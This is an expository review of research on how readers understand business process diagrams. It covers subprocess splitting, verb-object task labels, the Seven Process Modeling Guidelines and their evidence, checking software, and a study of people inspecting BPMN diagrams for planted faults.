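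Suppose the author instead puts heating the pan and frying into a subprocess called "use the stove". The pan can heat while the batter rests, but the frying has to wait for the batter, so an arc would have to enter the subprocess in the middle. If the author leaves out this arc and starts the subprocess as soon as the batter is mixed, the cook may fry batter that hasn't rested. If the subprocess starts after the batter has rested, the pan heats later than it needs to. Both tasks use the stove, but they don't form a unit in the procedure. In a structured diagram, each split and its matching join enclose a part with one entry and one exit, so there are usually plenty of good places to cut.

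Zugal and colleagues set two conditions for subprocesses in declarative diagrams, which consist of tasks and constraints such as "E can run only after C" instead of a fixed path. The tasks in a subprocess must serve a common purpose and be able to run without reference to individual tasks outside it. For example, reading the reviews, writing a response letter and working on the revision all serve the purpose of revising a paper. None of them may happen after the paper's acceptance, so a flat diagram needs three constraints. Grouping them in a subprocess called "revise paper" reduces these to one constraint on the whole subprocess. Splitting can therefore remove connections as well as hide them, if all the tasks in a subprocess have the same relationship to something outside it.

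Adding a subprocess to a declarative diagram can also change which rules its author can express. For example, "Work on revision" can be compulsory whenever somebody revises the paper but unnecessary otherwise. Zugal and colleagues show that some rules of this kind cannot be expressed in a flat diagram with the same set of constraints. Researchers who compare flat and split declarative diagrams therefore have to make sure that both describe the same procedure.

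Parts of a diagram can depend on each other even when no arc connects them. One of the logistics fragments depends on the state of both a container and a data file, so readers need to know what happens to both elsewhere. An author who counts only arcs would miss these dependencies. If most questions about one part also involve another part's data or messages, the two parts probably belong on the same page.

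Software can choose subprocesses by looking for parts of a diagram that have many connections inside and few to the outside. Reijers and colleagues explored several kinds of criteria for choosing subprocesses automatically and considered this one the most promising. This makes sense because readers may have to turn to another page to follow a connection between subprocesses. Newer software for diagrams generated from company records similarly groups kinds of business object that are strongly linked, scoring the links by the objects' behavior, their structure and how often they occur together.

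The evidence that any particular criterion helps readers is still thin. *Criteria and Heuristics for Business Process Model Decomposition* compares a method that cuts at breakpoints in the process with one based on data. The two methods produced very similar diagrams, but the comparison used metrics, not human readers. Johannsen, Leist and Braunnagel tested readers and found that diagrams were easier to understand if they satisfied all five of Wand and Weber's conditions for a good decomposition, which include weak links between parts. They did not test an undivided diagram, so their experiment does not show whether splitting a diagram well makes it easier to understand than leaving it whole.

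Zugal and colleagues report recommended subprocess sizes ranging from 5–7 elements to 50. The size strongly affects how often readers have to switch pages. Dividing 100 elements into 20 equal parts puts only 4 percent of pairs of elements on the same page, compared with 49 percent for two equal parts. In the logistics process, about 15 percent of the pairs of tasks were in the same fragment, although half of the statements in the experiment concerned such pairs. Real questions are more often about neighboring tasks than about random pairs, so well-placed cuts cause less page switching than these percentages suggest. The percentages are still a reason not to make the parts as small as possible.

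Even a subprocess with one entry and one exit can be misleading on its own page. If the main diagram puts the subprocess inside a loop, nothing on that page shows that two tasks on different branches of an XOR-split can both occur in the same run. Most of Figl and Laue's students missed this even with the loop on the same page. The modeler can move the whole loop into the subprocess or note on the subprocess's page that it may run more than once.

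## Task labels: wording and its effect on reading

On the main page of a split diagram, a reader who doesn't open a subprocess can tell what it does only from its name. Readers also depend on the names of ordinary tasks, because the arcs and connectors show when a task runs but not what it does. Several of the comprehension experiments, including the 73-student study, used letters as task names to exclude the effect of wording.

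### Verbs, nouns and the rest

Mendling, Reijers and van der Aalst (2009), in *Seven Process Modeling Guidelines (7PMG)*, distinguish two popular labeling styles and group all other labels together. Their examples come from a Dutch government agency's diagram of how it handles complaints. "Inform complainant" has a verb and an object, "Complaint analysis" turns the action into a noun, and "Incident agenda", which fits neither style, names no action. Guideline 6 recommends the verb-object style.

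The agency's diagram labels two different tasks "Archiving system". On one branch, the agency files a complaint that it has analyzed itself, and on another it files the referral of a complaint that it has passed on. The labels "Archive complaint" and "Archive referral" would have distinguished them. The diagram also uses inconsistent terms for people. A "customer" arrives at the desk, there is a "client contact procedure", and at the end somebody informs the "complainant". These are apparently all the same person, but a newcomer can't be sure.

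Readers can often work out what a poor label means from the elements around it. For example, the event "Complaint must be archived" comes just before one of the "Archiving system" tasks and supplies the missing verb and object. Mendling and colleagues remove such events from their improved diagram because the events add little and take up space. This is safe only if the modeler also rewrites the task's label, since otherwise the diagram loses the verb. BPMN diagrams have fewer events, so their task labels more often have to be clear on their own.

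Leopold, Smirnov and Mendling (2011), in *Recognising Activity Labeling Styles in Business Process Models*, sorted the task labels in the 604 SAP diagrams into five styles.

| Style | Example | Where the action is |
|---|---|---|
| Verb phrase | Create invoice | verb at the start |
| Noun phrase | Invoice creation | noun at the end |
| Noun phrase with "of" | Creation of invoice | noun at the start |
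| Gerund | Creating invoice | "-ing" form at the start |
| Irregular | LIFO: Valuation: Pool level | unclear |

Only about 3 percent of the labels are irregular, but the other 97 percent don't necessarily all name an action. The researchers recognize irregular labels mainly by their colons and hyphens, and their software classes any label that fits no other category as a "noun phrase". SAP's diagram for returned deliveries has a task called "Warehouse", which would count as a noun phrase even though it names no action. Another task in the same diagram, "Shipping", names an action but no object.

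Some labels cover several tasks at once, such as "Installation, dismantling and modification of equipment". Leopold and colleagues note that this label could be split into three. A reader can't tell from the combined label whether the technicians do all three jobs, and in what order, or only the one a customer needs. Three separate tasks would need arcs or connectors between them, which would show which is meant. Moving control flow into the labels therefore reduces a diagram's node count and makes it look simpler on nearly every metric, without making it easier to understand.

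### Two meanings of "Plan data transfer"

An SAP diagram for planning the finances of profit centers includes a task whose label begins "Plan data transfer". The task is to transfer plan data, as a neighboring event shows ("Plan data transferred from other applications"), but most readers would probably think it is to plan a transfer of data. A reader who makes this mistake will think that the data have yet to move when the next task starts.

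Some task labels are ambiguous because many English words can be either a noun or a verb. Leopold and colleagues give "purchase" as an example. In the SAP label "purchase requisition processing", the action could be the purchase or the processing. German has less of this problem because its infinitives have their own ending and its nouns are capitalized. Findings about English labels may therefore not apply to German ones.

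Mixing label styles in one diagram makes misreading more likely. The profit center diagram also has a task called "Create plan for profit center", and a reader who has just seen one label start with a verb will expect the next to do the same. Even specialists can be inconsistent about these labels. Leopold and colleagues treat "plan the integration" as a misreading of "Plan integration of profit centers", but a page earlier they list "Plan integration" as an example of a verb followed by an object.

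A label can follow Guideline 6's verb-object style and still be ambiguous. "Plan data transfer" could mean planning a data transfer or transferring plan data. If the second is meant, "Transfer plan data" is clearer, but readers can rely on the first word being a verb only if they know that every label in the diagram follows the guideline. Using one style throughout may therefore matter as much as which style it is. A label that follows the guideline can also be vague. "Process complaint" follows it but is less specific than "Complaint analysis", which does not.

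### Ratings by 29 postgraduates

The advice to start a task label with a verb is much older than the evidence for it. In the 1970s, IBM's HIPO method for documenting computer systems recommended starting a module's name with an active verb, and Sun Microsystems gave programmers similar advice in 1999.

Mendling and Reijers (2008), in *The Impact of Activity Labeling Styles on Process Model Quality*, set out to test whether the advice holds for process diagrams. They found three labeling styles in the SAP collection that seemed to differ in ambiguity, and designed a survey to compare them. Mendling, Reijers and Recker (2010) give the fuller account in *Activity labeling in process modeling*. In the survey, 29 postgraduates at Eindhoven University of Technology rated verb-object labels as significantly less ambiguous and more useful than action-noun labels or labels of neither kind.

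The study collected opinions about labels and did not count how often people misread them. But the guidelines paper, in its review of earlier work, cites the study as showing that verb-object labels help people understand diagrams better. The difference matters because students' ratings of difficulty in the 73-student study had little to do with their scores.

Ambiguity ratings could miss the most misleading labels, because someone who sees only one meaning in "Plan data transfer" will rate it as clear even if that meaning is wrong. A better test would give two groups the same diagram with different labels and ask both what happens to the plan data.

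Labels that start with a verb are easy to adopt. "Create invoice" is no longer than "Invoice creation", and renaming a task adds no elements to the diagram. People drawing diagrams don't need strong evidence to prefer the verb form, but 29 ratings from one university are not enough to estimate how many mistakes it prevents.

### Letters against words

Mendling and Strembeck tested whether text labels affect comprehension. According to Melcher and Seese, who review the experiment, 42 students and practitioners filled in an online questionnaire about six diagrams with the same number of tasks. Each diagram had one version labeled with capital letters and another with ordinary text. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to letters or text and asked six yes/no questions about each diagram's structure and behavior, for a maximum score of 36.

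The two groups' scores did not differ significantly. But with about 21 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Words could have moderately helped or harmed readers without producing a significant difference.

The researchers also found a strong negative correlation between the total length of a diagram's text labels and the number of correct answers. This is limited evidence for short labels because it compares only six diagrams. With six data points, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 in absolute value to be statistically significant. The diagrams also showed different procedures, and a complicated procedure may need longer labels. Melcher and Seese's complaint that too many things varied at once applies here, although it applies less to the comparison of letters with text, where each diagram served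 as its own control.

If people who read the letter versions also did badly on the diagrams that had long labels in the text version, label length can't be the cause. It is also a little odd that the letter group had no clear advantage, since its labels were as short as possible. Perhaps the words helped readers enough to make up for their length, or length didn't matter much.

*Factors of process model comprehension* (Mendling, Strembeck and Recker, 2012) reports four later experiments that found a clearer effect. It concluded that meaningful labels made it harder for readers to answer questions about control flow, while theoretical knowledge of process modeling helped them. If so, experiments that label tasks with letters overestimate how well people follow the order of tasks in real diagrams, where the labels are words.

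### Why readers need the words anyway

All of these questions were about control flow, and a reader can answer them without knowing what the tasks are, so the results don't show that diagrams are better without words. Someone who checks a diagram before a company uses it also has to decide whether the steps make sense, and needs the labels to do that.

In a diagram of a bank that pays out a loan before it assesses the risk, letter labels show only that C runs before D. A reader can report this order correctly without realizing that anything is wrong. Word labels give the reader a chance to notice the fault. But the reader also knows that banks assess the risk first, so they may assume the diagram shows that order without following the arcs, and miss the fault.

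Words in task labels could make a diagram harder to understand in at least two ways. They may take up working memory that readers need to keep track of splits and joins. If so, they should do similar harm on all equally hard questions, and longer labels should do more harm. Or readers may answer from what they know about the procedure instead of from the diagram. If so, mistakes should be concentrated where the diagram differs from what readers expect, and words should improve answers where it doesn't.

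The second possibility is more worrying for a reviewer, because faults often occur where a diagram departs from the usual procedure. Experimenters could test it by reversing two familiar steps in a diagram, labelling the steps with letters for one group and words for the other, and asking both groups about the order. An overall score would hide the effect if word labels made familiar orders easier to read and unfamiliar ones harder.

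For now, a reviewer can first trace the arcs and list what has to happen before a critical task, ignoring whether it seems sensible, and then compare that list with how the procedure should work. Separating these steps might keep the reviewer's expectations from affecting the tracing, though this is a guess based on the letter experiments. Cutting labels down to a single word, such as "Shipping" or "Warehouse", is a worse idea because it removes information the reviewer needs for the comparison.

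### Software that checks labels

Large companies have thousands of diagrams, so they need software to find poor labels. Ordinary language software of the time used the rest of the sentence to work out whether a word was a noun or a verb, so it was little use for labels, many of which have only two words. Leopold and colleagues' program gets context from the events around a task instead.

In "Plan data transfer", "plan" could be a verb, so the program searches the neighboring events for the same word. It finds "Plan data transferred from other applications". A tagging program should identify "plan" as a noun there, so the program classifies it as a noun in the first label too. If the events don't help, it checks how it has already classified the word elsewhere in the diagram. If that fails too, it looks up the word's more likely use in WordNet, a lexical database of English.

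The middle step assumes that a word plays the same role throughout a diagram. If one task is "Plan data transfer" and another is "Plan budget", the program can misclassify the second. This weakness affects diagrams with mixed label styles, which most need checking. The program also has less information to use in BPMN diagrams.

Leopold and colleagues report good results on SAP's labels, both in the share of poor labels the program finds and in the share of its warnings that are justified. But they had derived the five styles from the same collection, so the test does not show how well the program works on other collections. In *Using Hidden Markov Models for the accurate linguistic analysis of process model activity labels* (2019), Leopold, van der Aa and colleagues later criticized the specialized technique then available because its performance varied greatly between collections. They instead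 used a statistical method that infers each word's role, such as action or object, from the sequence of words in the label.

Commercial label checks can be cruder. SAP's Signavio modeling tools check labels for consistency by looking for exact text patterns, as SAP's *Action Noun Classification in Modeling Rule 3.1* explains. If any pattern matches, the tool treats the label as an action noun, even if the label seems to contain a verb. One pattern is an adjective followed by a word that can only be a noun. Taken literally, this would flag "Clean kitchen", because "clean" can be an adjective, although most people would read the label as an instruction. Reviewing each warning before renaming a label can catch such errors.

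These programs check grammar, so a label can pass even if it misdescribes the task. If the Dutch agency renamed both of its "Archiving system" tasks "Archive complaint", both labels would follow guideline 6. Only someone who knows the procedure would notice that one of the tasks is to file a referral.

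## The Seven Process Modeling Guidelines

The verb-object rule is the sixth of seven guidelines that Mendling and colleagues wrote for people who draw process diagrams only occasionally. A single documentation project can produce thousands of diagrams, many of them by such people. Existing quality frameworks were too abstract for them, and the practical tips in circulation had little research behind them. The seven guidelines are short enough to remember:

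1. Use as few elements as possible.
2. Minimize the routing paths per element, meaning the arcs that enter and leave it.
3. Use one start event and one end event.
4. Make the diagram as structured as possible.
5. Avoid OR connectors.
6. Give tasks verb-object labels.
7. Split up a diagram with more than 50 elements.

Most procedures can be drawn in several ways that allow the same behavior, and the guidelines are meant for choosing among them. They don't help decide what belongs in the diagram or whether it matches what people actually do. Deleting a rarely used branch makes a diagram smaller, but it doesn't count as applying guideline 1, because the diagram then describes a different procedure.

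### The complaint procedure, redrawn

The worked example is the Dutch agency's complaint diagram, which supplied labels for the previous section. A complaint arrives by phone, at the desk or by letter, and the agency records each kind differently. It then refers the complaint internally or externally, or analyzes it itself. An internal referral goes on the incident agenda, while an external one needs confirmation by phone. The agency archives both kinds of referral and informs the complainant. After analyzing a complaint itself, it archives the complaint, contacts the complainant and sometimes follows up.

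Mendling and colleagues apply the guidelines in turn. Following guideline 1, they remove the ten events between start and end, most of which only indicate the next task. Guideline 2 applies to an XOR connector with six arcs, three from the ways of recording a complaint and three to the ways of dealing with it. They replace it with a join followed by a split, which together behave the same way but have fewer arcs each. Following guideline 3, they replace the phone call, the customer at the desk and the letter with a single start event, "Customer has complaint", and merge the two end events into one.

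In the original diagram, both kinds of referral shared one archiving task, which they reached through connectors that did not pair up. Applying Guideline 4 gives each kind a separate archiving task inside its own AND block.

Applying guideline 5 removes an OR-join that waited for the archiving, the contact and, if there was one, the follow-up. Only the follow-up is optional, so the revised diagram puts it in an XOR block with an empty second branch. Every branch into the join now completes whether or not the agency follows up, so an AND-join can replace the OR-join.

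Applying Guideline 6 shortens "Complaint to be written down with form AZ2" to "Write down complaint". Mendling and colleagues point out that the form number may matter for some purposes, and their drawing keeps it in brackets. The new label "Refer customer internally" is not an improvement on "Refer with form B4", because the agency refers the complaint, not the customer. The revised diagram still calls the same person a customer, a client and a complainant. Guideline 7 does not apply, because the original diagram has only 37 elements.

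The revised diagram has 31. Mendling and colleagues give only the totals, but counting by type shows where the reduction comes from.

| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 15 | 2 |
| Tasks | 13 | 15 |
| Connectors | 9 | 14 |
| All elements | 37 | 31 |

The diagram lost 13 events and gained two tasks and five connectors. A BPMN version would have started at 27 elements, because it would not have needed the ten events in the middle, and the same changes would have made it four elements larger. The diagram in the example therefore shrank mostly because it was drawn in EPC notation.

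The 14 connectors form seven matching pairs, which rules out deadlocks, so having more connectors is not necessarily bad here. But in the 2,003 industrial diagrams, errors correlated slightly more strongly with the number of connectors than with the number of nodes. "Archive internal complaint" is also now inside three blocks.

Mendling and colleagues state that the two diagrams behave identically except for names and steps that do nothing. But the revised diagram has a task called "Refer customer", just before the choice between internal and external referral, that has no counterpart in the original. The claim can be true only if this task does nothing, in which case following guideline 1 would mean removing it. The researchers also say the revised diagram is easier to understand, but they did not test either version on readers.

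### Conflicts between the guidelines

In the example, following guidelines 2, 4 and 5 added elements, which conflicts with guideline 1. Guideline 2 adds more elements when the connector is larger. An XOR-split with eight branches has nine arcs. A two-way split has only three, but it takes seven of them to separate eight branches, and seven more connectors to join the branches again in matching pairs. The reader then has to follow several small choices instead of seeing all eight branches at one split.

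The evidence for guideline 2 does not show that this trade is worthwhile. In the 73-student study, diagrams whose connectors had more arcs got lower scores, but those diagrams also differed in their routing. Nobody had replaced a busy connector with several small ones that do the same thing.

Guideline 7 conflicts with guidelines 1 and 3, because each subprocess adds a start and an end event to the total.

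### A ranking by 21 professionals

To help people choose between conflicting guidelines, Mendling and colleagues held two workshops, one with seven modelers from a Berlin community of practitioners and one with 14 from the Dutch practice of a consultancy. On average, the participants had five years of experience and had drawn more than 50 diagrams. After hearing the guidelines presented, each participant ranked them from 1 (most potential to improve understanding) to 7 (least). Ties were allowed as long as each person's ranks added up to 28.

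| Guideline | Sum of ranks | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Structured | 58.5 | 2.8 |
| 7. Split above 50 elements | 73.5 | 3.5 |
| 1. Few elements | 80.5 | 3.8 |
| 6. Verb-object labels | 84 | 4.0 |
| 2. Few arcs per element | 86.5 | 4.1 |
| 3. One start, one end | 101 | 4.8 |
| 5. No OR connectors | 104 | 5.0 |

If the professionals had no shared preferences, each sum would be about 84. The sums differ by more than chance would explain (p = 0.02 in a Friedman test, which compares rankings), but the professionals agreed only weakly. Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings, was 0.12. In a standard follow-up test, structure ranked significantly above the bottom two guidelines, and no other difference was significant.

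Mendling and colleagues nevertheless use the ranking to settle the conflict between guidelines 1 and 2. Because guideline 1 ranks higher, they recommend splitting only connectors with unusually many arcs. The advice may be sensible, but the two guidelines are less than a third of a rank apart. The researchers acknowledge that 21 people are a small basis for the ranking and that it is too coarse to decide individual cases.

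The ranking also reflects opinions, which the experiments don't always support. The professionals ranked structure first, but in the experiment with eight pairs of diagrams, it made little difference to readers on average. When asked what was missing from the guidelines, the professionals most often suggested drawing diagrams from left to right or from top to bottom. Figl and Strembeck later tested flow direction and found no significant advantage for left-to-right.

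### The evidence behind each guideline

According to Mendling and colleagues, each guideline "builds on strong empirical insights". For most of the guidelines, the strongest evidence concerns errors people made while drawing diagrams. The paper also cites the 73-student study as evidence about readers, but overstates the study's findings in two of these citations.

Guideline 1 cites the study to support the claim that larger diagrams are harder to understand, although all its diagrams had the same number of tasks. Guideline 4 cites it to support the claim that unstructured diagrams are harder to understand, but structuredness did not have the expected sign in that study. The paper's summary of the study also lists the number of OR-joins among the metrics associated with poorer understanding, but that correlation was not significant.

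The next table includes later studies as well as those the guidelines are based on.

| Guideline | Errors by authors | Scores of readers | Ratings and opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Few elements | More in larger diagrams | Lower for larger diagrams in two experiments, no effect in a third | Employees rated the largest of three diagrams hardest |
| 2. Few arcs per element | More with higher connector degree | Lower with higher connector degree, but from few diagrams | Ranked fifth by professionals |
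| 3. One start, one end | More with more starts and ends, but slightly fewer with more starts in the first SAP study | Some support, stronger for starts than for ends | Ranked sixth |
| 4. Structured | Fewer in structured diagrams | Mixed, with little difference on average | Ranked first |
| 5. No OR connectors | More with OR-joins | Weak evidence from one experiment | Ranked last |
| 6. Verb-object labels | None | None | 29 postgraduates rated them clearer and more useful |
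| 7. Split above 50 elements | More than half of the diagrams with at least 48 nodes were faulty | Mixed results for subprocesses | Readers rated flat diagrams easier |

Guideline 2 has the most consistent support from tests of readers, because Sánchez-González and colleagues also found lower scores where connectors had more arcs. For guideline 1, Recker found that readers scored lower on diagrams with more nodes, as did Sánchez-González and colleagues, but Mendling and Strembeck found no such effect. Mendling and Strembeck's six diagrams had equal numbers of tasks and may not have differed enough in size to show one.

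Large diagrams contain more errors, but that doesn't show that splitting them, as guideline 7 recommends, prevents errors. Two diagrams of 30 elements could easily have as many errors between them as one diagram of 60. Showing that splitting prevents errors would require comparing the same procedure drawn both ways, and the experiments that did this tested only people reading the diagrams, not people drawing them.

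### What the literature reviews conclude

In *Process Modeling Guidelines*, Avila (2018) narrowed 520 articles to 60 and found 45 guidelines in them. He graded the evidence that each guideline improves comprehension. The evidence is "strong" if every reported test that measured correct answers was significant, and "moderate" if only some were. It is "weak" if the researchers measured something else, such as reading time, errors by authors or opinions.

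Guideline 1 rates "strong" on this scale, guidelines 4 and 5 rate "moderate", and guideline 6 rates "weak". Guideline 2 rates "strong" for connectors but "weak" for elements in general. Guideline 3 rates "strong" for a single start and "moderate" for a single end.

These grades are probably too generous, because each guideline gets the highest grade that any study supports. One small experiment with a single significant result can earn a guideline a "strong", and later failures to replicate it can't lower the grade. For example, Avila rates the advice to keep the parts of a diagram separable as strong on the basis of an early result, although he notes that later studies did not reproduce it.

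Some grades also contradict his discussion. In his table, he rates the evidence for splitting up large diagrams as strong, but in the text he calls it weak or moderate at best and cites strong evidence that flat diagrams are easier to understand. He also rates the evidence for avoiding bends in arcs as strong, but writes that no study had found a significant effect.

The evidence also comes from a fairly small group of researchers. The eight most frequent authors contributed to 46 of the 60 articles, and one of them, Mendling, contributed to 26. Because the teams overlap, the articles are weaker evidence than 60 independent ones would be, though this doesn't make their results wrong.

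Avila also lists numerical limits calculated by Sánchez-González and colleagues, including 37 elements, 18 connectors and 34 arcs. Connecting 37 elements takes at least 36 arcs, so a connected diagram that stays within the arc limit can have at most 35 elements. Each limit was calculated separately, and together they are better treated as warnings than as a specification.

A later review, *A systematic literature review of process modeling guidelines and their empirical support* (Avila, dos Santos and colleagues, 2020), covers 793 articles and again arrives at 45 guidelines. It reports the evidence for each guideline and what the researchers measured, such as correct answers or error probability. This is better than a single grade because diagrams for software and diagrams for new employees require different evidence. Mendling is a co-author, so the review is not a fully independent judgment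 of his guidelines.

### Bruce Silver's objections

Bruce Silver, a consultant who wrote the book *BPMN Method and Style*, agrees with the guidelines on verb-object labels and a single start event but rejects much of the rest. In Method and Style's *Process Modeling Euro-Style*, he argues that matching each split with a join probably reduces errors, but that only software developers will accept this rule. He associates the rule with BPEL, a language for running processes automatically that relies heavily on nested blocks. To him, a structured model is one that people can view at several levels of detail.

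The evidence doesn't support his claim that only developers will accept matching splits and joins. The error-free diagrams among the 2,003 from industry had an average structuredness of 0.90, so many practitioners were already drawing mostly structured diagrams. The 21 professionals also ranked structure first. But both groups were largely from German-speaking countries and the Netherlands, and the professionals came from the researchers' own network, so modelers elsewhere may be less willing.

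His objection to guideline 5 is stronger. If a procedure allows any combination of several tasks, an OR connector is the most compact way to draw it. For example, if a diner chooses at least one of three pancake toppings, the diagram needs three tasks and two OR connectors. Without OR connectors, the author can draw a separate branch for each of the seven possible combinations, but each topping then appears four times, and the diagram grows to 12 tasks and 10 connectors. The author can also give each topping its own XOR block inside an AND block, as the follow-up does in the complaint diagram. That takes only 11 elements but also allows a plain pancake, which the original did not. Following guideline 5 added few elements to the complaint diagram because only one of its three branches was optional.

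Method and Style also objects to a single end event, because separate end events can show different outcomes. Suppose a subprocess called "assess claim" can end with "claim accepted" or "claim rejected", and the main diagram then has a choice with the same two labels. A reader can match each outcome to what happens next, but not if both paths lead to one end event called "claim assessed". Similarly, "complaint closed" in the revised complaint diagram covers both a complaint that the agency dealt with and one that it passed on.

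Guideline 3 is practical because most workflow software requires a single start and end, and a single end makes formal checking easier. But software can add a common end automatically, as the program that checked the SAP diagrams did. The statistical evidence for the guideline is also weaker than it looks, because larger diagrams tend to have both more end events and more errors. For a diagram that people will read, separate ends for separate outcomes seem better, especially once the modeler has followed guideline 7 and divided it into subprocesses.

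Silver also predicts that people told to minimize routing paths will leave out exceptions. Strictly speaking, this misreads guideline 2, which limits the arcs at each element, not the number of paths through the diagram. The prediction could still be right about casual modelers, because "Use as few elements as possible" is easy to remember and omits the condition that behavior must stay the same. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same written procedure, showing only one group the guidelines, and counting the exceptions in each group's diagrams.

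He objects to the 50-element limit mainly because "element" is unclear. He recommends 5 to 10 activities per page instead, which corresponds to about 17 to 35 elements given the average mix in the 2,003 EPCs. This is close to the limit of 20 to 30 that Reijers, who co-wrote the guidelines, favored at a 2009 tutorial, according to Column 2. Both recommendations are practitioners' or researchers' judgments, not experimental results.

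### Software that checks the guidelines

Column 2 also reported that, at the time of that tutorial, no commercial modeling tool suggested changes based on the guidelines. By 2017, tools such as Signavio's could check many rules. *A Guidelines Framework for Understandable BPMN Models* (Corradini, Ferrari and colleagues, 2017) added an open-source checker called BEBoP and a much longer list of guidelines for it to check.

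Corradini and colleagues collected about 100 guidelines from 89 papers and merged duplicates to leave 50. The list is specific to BPMN and also covers the use of its symbols and the appearance of the diagram, which the seven guidelines leave out. Where possible, they gave each guideline a metric and a limit so that software could check it. They did not rank the guidelines by importance, because they expected this to depend on where the diagram would be used. A guideline with experimental support can therefore appear beside one based on a practitioner's experience.

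BEBoP checked 11,294 diagrams from a public collection, the BPM Academic Initiative. Most diagrams followed most guidelines, but many broke some that are considered fundamental in the literature. Larger diagrams broke more guidelines on average. Because these results only describe how people draw diagrams, they can't show whether a diagram with fewer violations is easier to read.

Mendling and colleagues also suggest letting software improve diagrams automatically. It would try changes that preserve a diagram's behavior and keep those that improve its score on a quality function, such as the regression function for error probability. The regression function would be a poor target. If the software inserted ten do-nothing events in a row right after the start of the loan request diagram, the diagram would grow from 27 to 37 nodes, but structuredness would rise from 0.556 to 0.676 and separability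 from 0.44 to 0.60, because both are calculated relative to size. The predicted error probability would fall from 94 to 81 percent, so the software would keep the change even though it breaks guideline 1. A function that predicts errors in diagrams people drew normally can stop predicting them once a program optimizes for it.

The same researchers also suggest using the guidelines to assess the people who draw diagrams, because they assume that good modelers follow the guidelines intuitively. In principle, a program such as BEBoP could also grade diagrams written by language models. But the guidelines, by design, don't cover content, so a diagram can get a good grade while misrepresenting the procedure. If a language model omitted external referrals from the agency's procedure, the revised diagram would shrink from 31 elements to 24 and remain fully structured. It would do better on guideline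 1 even though a third of the agency's options were missing. A grade for form is therefore useful only after somebody has compared the diagram with the procedure.

### Trials of the guidelines in use

Even if each guideline has evidence behind it, the seven may not work as a set. People may not manage to apply them, or may improve one aspect of a diagram while making another worse.

Avila tested this with 13 students in Porto Alegre. Each student drew a BPMN diagram from a written description, then received a list of 23 guidelines, chosen mostly from his review, and drew a second diagram of a different procedure. Half the students had the procedures in the opposite order, so a harder procedure could not by itself explain a change. Avila counted how many guidelines each diagram broke at least once, leaving out five on which the students did not differ.

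Excluding two students whose diagrams had serious syntax errors, the students broke an average of 6.73 guidelines before seeing the list and 7.45 afterward. The increase was not significant. With only 11 students, the results are compatible with anything from about one fewer broken guideline to between two and three more. The students did not rate the second diagram as significantly better or harder to draw. They found the guidelines useful but had trouble understanding how to apply some of them.

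This is weak evidence against the seven guidelines, because all 13 students had already learned them in their course and the trial tested whether a longer list adds anything. The second diagram also came at the end of a session that took about 80 minutes on average, so tiredness may have offset a benefit. And because Avila counted broken guidelines, even a large improvement would not have shown that the diagrams were easier to understand.

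The later *An Experiment to Analyze the Use of Process Modeling Guidelines* (Avila, Cigana and colleagues, 2019) covers 21 students on two occasions, with a similar design and 20 guidelines. It concludes that the students would be more receptive if the guidelines were easier to understand and use, which somewhat supports keeping the list as short as seven.

Employees at Statoil, a Norwegian oil company, had trouble understanding some of its diagrams. Heggset, Krogstie and Wesenberg (2015), in *The Influence of Syntactic Quality on Pragmatic Quality of Enterprise Process Models*, found that some of these diagrams had more syntax problems than others of the same size. They corrected the syntax of several and tested whether readers understood them better. The results were mixed, and some kinds of error seemed to hinder readers more than others. The corrections followed a different and longer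 set of rules, so the trial doesn't test the seven guidelines directly. But it suggests that the number of violations a checker finds is a poor guide to what will confuse a reader, because one misleading connector can matter more than several harmless violations.

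## Finding faults in diagrams and in AI agents' plans

Software can check a diagram for deadlocks, odd labels and excess elements, but it can't check whether the diagram describes the right procedure. A person has to read the diagram and look for those faults, which is a different task from answering questions in a comprehension test.

Readers who are given a test question know where to look. Someone asked whether a diner can have only sugar on a pancake will go straight to the toppings, follow the sugar branch to the AND-join and probably discover the deadlock. A reviewer who gets the same diagram without the question may never think of that case. The 73 students answered only eight of the 1,225 possible questions about each diagram, and the researchers chose those eight, whereas a reviewer has to decide which questions are worth asking.

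Unlike someone taking a test with a fixed set of questions, a reviewer also has to decide when to stop, without knowing whether any faults remain or whether there were any to begin with. Reviewers can miss faults, report faults that aren't there, or, if they are allowed to edit, break a correct diagram by trying to fix it.

### Twelve people and 39 planted faults

Haisjackl, Soffer and colleagues (2016), in *How do humans inspect BPMN models*, planted faults in two BPMN diagrams and asked 12 people to find as many as they could while thinking aloud. Six were students, four were academics and two were professionals, and all had at least two years of modeling experience. The smaller diagram showed how a company sells custom muesli and had 13 tasks, at least 34 elements in all, and 14 faults. The larger one, about developing a new product, had 45 tasks, at least 63 elements in all, and 25 faults.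 Participants worked on paper without a written description of either procedure, because the researchers did not want them to compare text and diagram line by line. The researchers therefore could not include missing tasks among the faults, since nobody could have noticed them without knowing the procedure.

The table shows how often participants found the main types of fault.

| Planted fault | Number | Found |
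|---|---|---|
| Absurd task, such as "go for a smoke" | 3 | 92% |
| Error at an AND or XOR connector | 10 | 88% |
| Missing connector where paths split or join | 2 | 75% |
| Poor task label | 5 | 63% |
| Out-of-place task with a more plausible name | 2 | 63% |
| Arcs that run from right to left | 3 | 39% |
| Customer may have to pay twice; two departments' names swapped | 2 | 29% |
| Error at an event-based gateway | 2 | 25% |
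| Unnecessary line crossing | 3 | 17% |

(An event-based gateway is a split that waits to see which of several events happens first, such as a reply or a timeout.)

Participants were best at finding absurd tasks and errors at ordinary connectors. Software can already find most of the connector errors. Two other faults involved no absurd or odd task, and only a person could find them. Participants missed these in 17 of 24 cases, and at most four of the 12 participants noticed either one. A fault such as charging customers twice also does a company more harm than a few missing arrows. The miss rate is very rough because it comes from only two faults, but it suggests that human reviewers should leave connector errors to software and spend their time on content.

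Participants found 66 percent of the faults in the larger diagram but only 40 percent in the smaller one. (The paper gives the second figure as 41.67 percent, but 67 of 168 is 39.9 percent.) The two diagrams contained different faults, so this gap does not show that larger diagrams are easier to review. Both event-based gateway errors were in the smaller diagram, and nine of the ten errors at AND and XOR connectors were in the larger one. Ten of the 12 participants found the one connector error in the smaller diagram, and an average of 10.6 found each of the nine in the larger diagram. These results give no sign that size made connector errors harder to find, but one fault in the smaller diagram is very little to base a comparison on.

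Participants also reported 42 faults in each diagram that weren't real. In the smaller diagram, these false alarms made up 39 percent of everything participants marked, and most came from not knowing BPMN well enough. For example, one participant insisted that at least two tasks must follow a certain message event.

These figures probably overstate how well human reviewers find faults at work. The participants knew that the diagrams had faults and had nothing else to do during the session. A reviewer at work may see many correct diagrams for every faulty one, and people find it harder to keep checking carefully when they rarely find a fault.

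### Why readers missed faults and when they stopped

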